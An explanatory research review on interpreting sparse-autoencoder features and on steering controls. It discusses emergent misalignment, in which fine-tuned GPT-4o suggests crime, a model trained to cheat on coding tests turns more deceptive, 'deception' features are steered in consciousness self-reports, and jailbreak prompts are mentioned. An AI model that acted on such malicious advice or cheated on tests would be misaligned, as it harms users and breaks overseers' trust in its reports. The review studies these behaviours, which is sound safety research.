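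As a control, the team tried an SAE that other researchers had trained for the same model on ordinary text. It did not separate the groups at all, even when the team used only the 50 features that differed most between them. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their own SAE had mostly learned how complete the solutions in its training data were.

Completeness probably explains only part of the difference. When the team removed digits and answer formatting from the text, the word-based classifier did almost as well, so the groups must differ in other wording too. Some of those differences could reflect better reasoning, or just different kinds of problem. A fairer comparison would use right and wrong solutions to the same problems, all finished and of similar length. A feature that still distinguished right from wrong solutions could not be relying on the presence of the box.

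Form and reasoning may be hard to separate inside the model as well. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, trained an SAE on the step-by-step solutions of another small DeepSeek model and suppressed the SAE's three most active features while the model was thinking. The model's mathematical notation and boxed answers deteriorated. Suppressing one of the features also made the model write longer, more repetitive text, with more remarks about its own progress. Cheng and colleagues infer that reasoning and formatting rely on overlapping features. However, they chose these features for their total activation, and the most active features may be needed for any kind of writing.

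## A “toxic persona” feature tested by changing the model

Some labels matter because developers might use them to judge whether a model is safe. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied such a case at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who looked for backtracking.) Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning (further training) OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues got the same effect with bad advice. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

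### From 2.1 million features to ten

To find out what had changed inside the model, the team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's base version. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to draw out bad behaviour, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen across nine misaligned models.

They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misaligned answers. For each of these they tried 15 strengths and used the highest one that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. Ten features remained, of which "toxic persona" controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

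### The evidence for the label

The published top examples from web text include airmen joking about firing into mansions, a mock-patriotic history of Texas and a news report on an award for sexist remarks. Wang and colleagues describe the pattern as quotes from morally questionable characters, a description that fits the airmen better than the news report. In chat data, the feature fired most on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training.

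The team tested the jailbreak pattern on 15,000 jailbreaks and 15,000 ordinary prompts from other collections. A language model marked the prompts that described a transgressive persona in detail. The feature's peak activation separated the marked prompts from ordinary prompts with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. The other jailbreaks are good near misses because they are also jailbreaks but lack a detailed transgressive persona. Testing detailed but harmless personas, such as a cheerful pirate, would also show whether the feature responds to toxicity or to any elaborate character.

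| Claim | Evidence | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| The top examples share a pattern | Web and chat examples | Readers who don't know the hypothesis |
| The label predicts firing on new text | The jailbreak test | Harmless personas |
| The pattern would not appear under a null baseline | Little direct evidence | Random directions or an untrained model |
| The model uses the feature as the label suggests | Steering in both directions | Random directions of equal size |

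As a control for the feature's rise, the team fine-tuned models on correct advice. The change in the feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This result is less impressive because the team had chosen the feature for its increased activation in misaligned models.

Results from other models are more informative. The feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although misalignment appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The models trained on 5% bad data scored zero for misalignment, so the increase was more a sign of bad data than of misalignment in those models. The feature also became more active in a GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others. But its activity hardly rose in models fine-tuned on human-written data,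 even though some of those models gave misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues think those answers had a different cause, since they came with a lot of incoherence.

That incoherence is a reason to test random directions as a control. In the models trained on human data, misalignment fell below 1% when the team allowed only 5% of answers to be incoherent, but the steering experiments allowed 10%. Steering that strongly in a random direction might also produce some malicious answers, and the team describes no such test. Their ten features include "first person narrative" and "misc. fiction/narration", whose labels don't suggest misalignment.

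General damage is still unlikely to explain the whole result. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Adding the toxic persona direction also made GPT-4o better at predicting every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting almost every good one, so fine-tuning on bad advice would tend to strengthen it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models close to normal.

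The feature's link to misalignment is therefore well supported. The evidence for calling it a "persona" is weaker, because we would expect most of the same results if the feature represented "villainous speech".

### Deception features and reports of experience

Much more depends on the labels in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025). The researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focus, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious while steering two to four features at a time, with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty". The model said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features turned down, and in 16% with them turned up.

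Berg and colleagues argue that if these claims were role-play, turning up deception and role-play features should have produced more of them. They infer that the model may instead be role-playing its denials, though they don't claim that it is conscious.

Moving activations along certain directions changes the model's answer from yes to no, and only the label "deception" makes this look like evidence about honesty. Yet *The state of AI consciousness research*, an overview, lists the result under "Self-reports that strengthen when deception is suppressed". Goodfire, the company that trained the SAE, generated the labels automatically, and it warns that evaluating steering depends on earlier steps such as getting good labels.

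As one check on the labels, Berg and colleagues tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model was truthful 44% of the time with the features turned down and 20% with them turned up. They report no score for the unsteered model. If that score were 60%, for example, steering in either direction would have made the model less truthful.

The answers could also come from features that make the model write about fakery without making it deceive anyone. With the features turned up, one reply was "My words are a fabrication of awareness." One of the features was labeled as being about concealing an artificial nature, but turning it up made the model deny being conscious, and the published denials often describe the model as a machine or program.

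Turning the features down may only loosen the model's training to deny consciousness. Berg and colleagues reply that the same steering produced no claims of experience after prompts about Roman history or about consciousness as a concept. They also report that it had little effect on violent, sexual or political content, though the average toxicity rating was 1.00 out of 5 with the features turned down and 2.05 with them turned up. These results are evidence against a general tendency to say yes or a general loosening of safety training. The steering could still have a narrower effect on trained denials, and Berg and colleagues accept that settling this would take comparisons with base models. They also didn't steer with random directions or unrelated features, so it isn't known whether those would have the same effect as features labelled "deception".

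### Detecting a concept and producing it

A label usually describes the texts on which a feature fires, while steering depends on what its direction does to the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two separately. They first listed the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most favours when the model's output layer reads it directly. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the *output score*, they steered the model on the neutral phrase "In my experience," and took the token on the list that the model then ranked highest. If its rank is *r*, its probability is *p* and the vocabulary has *V* tokens, they computed

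$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

The output score is *P* with steering minus *P* without it.

One feature in Google's Gemma 2 models fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. When Arad and colleagues steered with it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word were always "primary". Steering with a feature that had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. A third feature, which detects "contact", scored fairly well on both, but steering with it made the model write "lenses". The label "contact" would correctly describe the text the feature fires on but not the effect of steering with it. Similarly, a feature that fires on instructions to role-play might push a model towards whatever usually follows such instructions.

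Few features scored high on both measures. Features in the first half of the layers mostly detected input, and those in the last third mostly affected output.

Steering can also succeed when a feature's label is wrong, because the feature's direction may mix several things. Suppose the direction is 0.8*u* + 0.6*w*, where *u* stands for deception and *w* for formal denials. If the answer depends only on *w*, turning the feature up still changes the answer, and a researcher who has read only the label will attribute the change to deception. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries edited facts about as well as a trained one, so a successful intervention is weak evidence of what each direction means.

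### Predicting an intervention from activations

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that activations on ordinary text generally can't determine what an intervention will do. In their simplest example, two numbers in the activation vector are always equal on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. More text won't reveal this, because the two numbers will still be equal.

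The model's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each number, supplies the missing information. If an intervention adds Δ to the activations *H* and *F* is the output, the predicted average effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\right]$$

In the example, the gradient is (0, 1). Raising the first number by 1 gives Δ = (1, 0), so α is 0. A regression on that number, however, would predict a change of 1.

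Guo and colleagues tested this on four models and eleven tasks, such as naming a country's language. When removing a feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of cases. A linear probe, which predicts the output from the feature's activation, was right in 17–35%. The probe did worse than coin-flipping partly because it used only the last token and because a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

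Features chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than features chosen by correlation. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that the features with the best activation statistics aren't the best for steering. But the gradient describes the effects of small changes. Its predictions failed for most features at five times their maximum activation, and the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used ten times the maximum. Guo and colleagues still recommend using activation scores to find candidates, as Wang and colleagues did before steering.

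### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, found that SAE features steered models worse than much simpler methods. Its score combines how well the output expresses a concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instruction. These are results for Gemma 2 9B, including a rerun by Arad and colleagues:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.08 | 1.07 |
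| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| SAE, original result | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Arad and colleagues describe a nearly threefold improvement over the original result, but part of it appeared in the rerun before they selected any features. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain that part. Selecting features also drops the concepts whose features have weak effects. The other methods' averages still include those concepts, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others.

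*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) also got close to LoRA's performance by using supervision to select and label features. Poor selection therefore explains much of the original gap. But prompting still scores about twice as high as the best SAE result in the table, and supervised selection loses one attraction of SAEs, that they need no labelled examples.

### Controls for a steering claim

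A steering experiment needs to be compared with an unsteered run and with several runs that add random vectors of the same length. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), the unsteered model had an average deception score of 6.2 on one task. Subtracting a supposed deception direction at strength 1.5 lowered the score to 3.7, but six random directions gave scores from 3.1 to 11.8, so at least one of them lowered it more. At strength 1, the deception direction gave 1.3 and the random ones gave 4.1 to 10.5, which is much better evidence that the deception direction has a specific effect. Six random directions are still too few, because a seventh would score below all of them one time in seven.

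Other features are a stricter comparison, because their directions also come from training. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) steers with random groups of other features, of the same size as the group under test, and checks whether the chosen group stands out. The comparison features should be about as easy to steer with as the ones under test. Ease of steering depends partly on how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is, according to *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026).

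The questions need controls too. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a model without steering always said no when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. With steering, it said yes up to 12–16% of the time. This is far below 96%, but asking Llama whether it has hands while the deception features are turned down would help interpret its claims to be conscious.

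Finally, a simpler method can control emergent misalignment without an SAE. Wang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many misaligned models more aligned. But Wang and colleagues found that the SAE led them to useful hypotheses faster than simpler methods did, because it gave them features they could interpret and then test.
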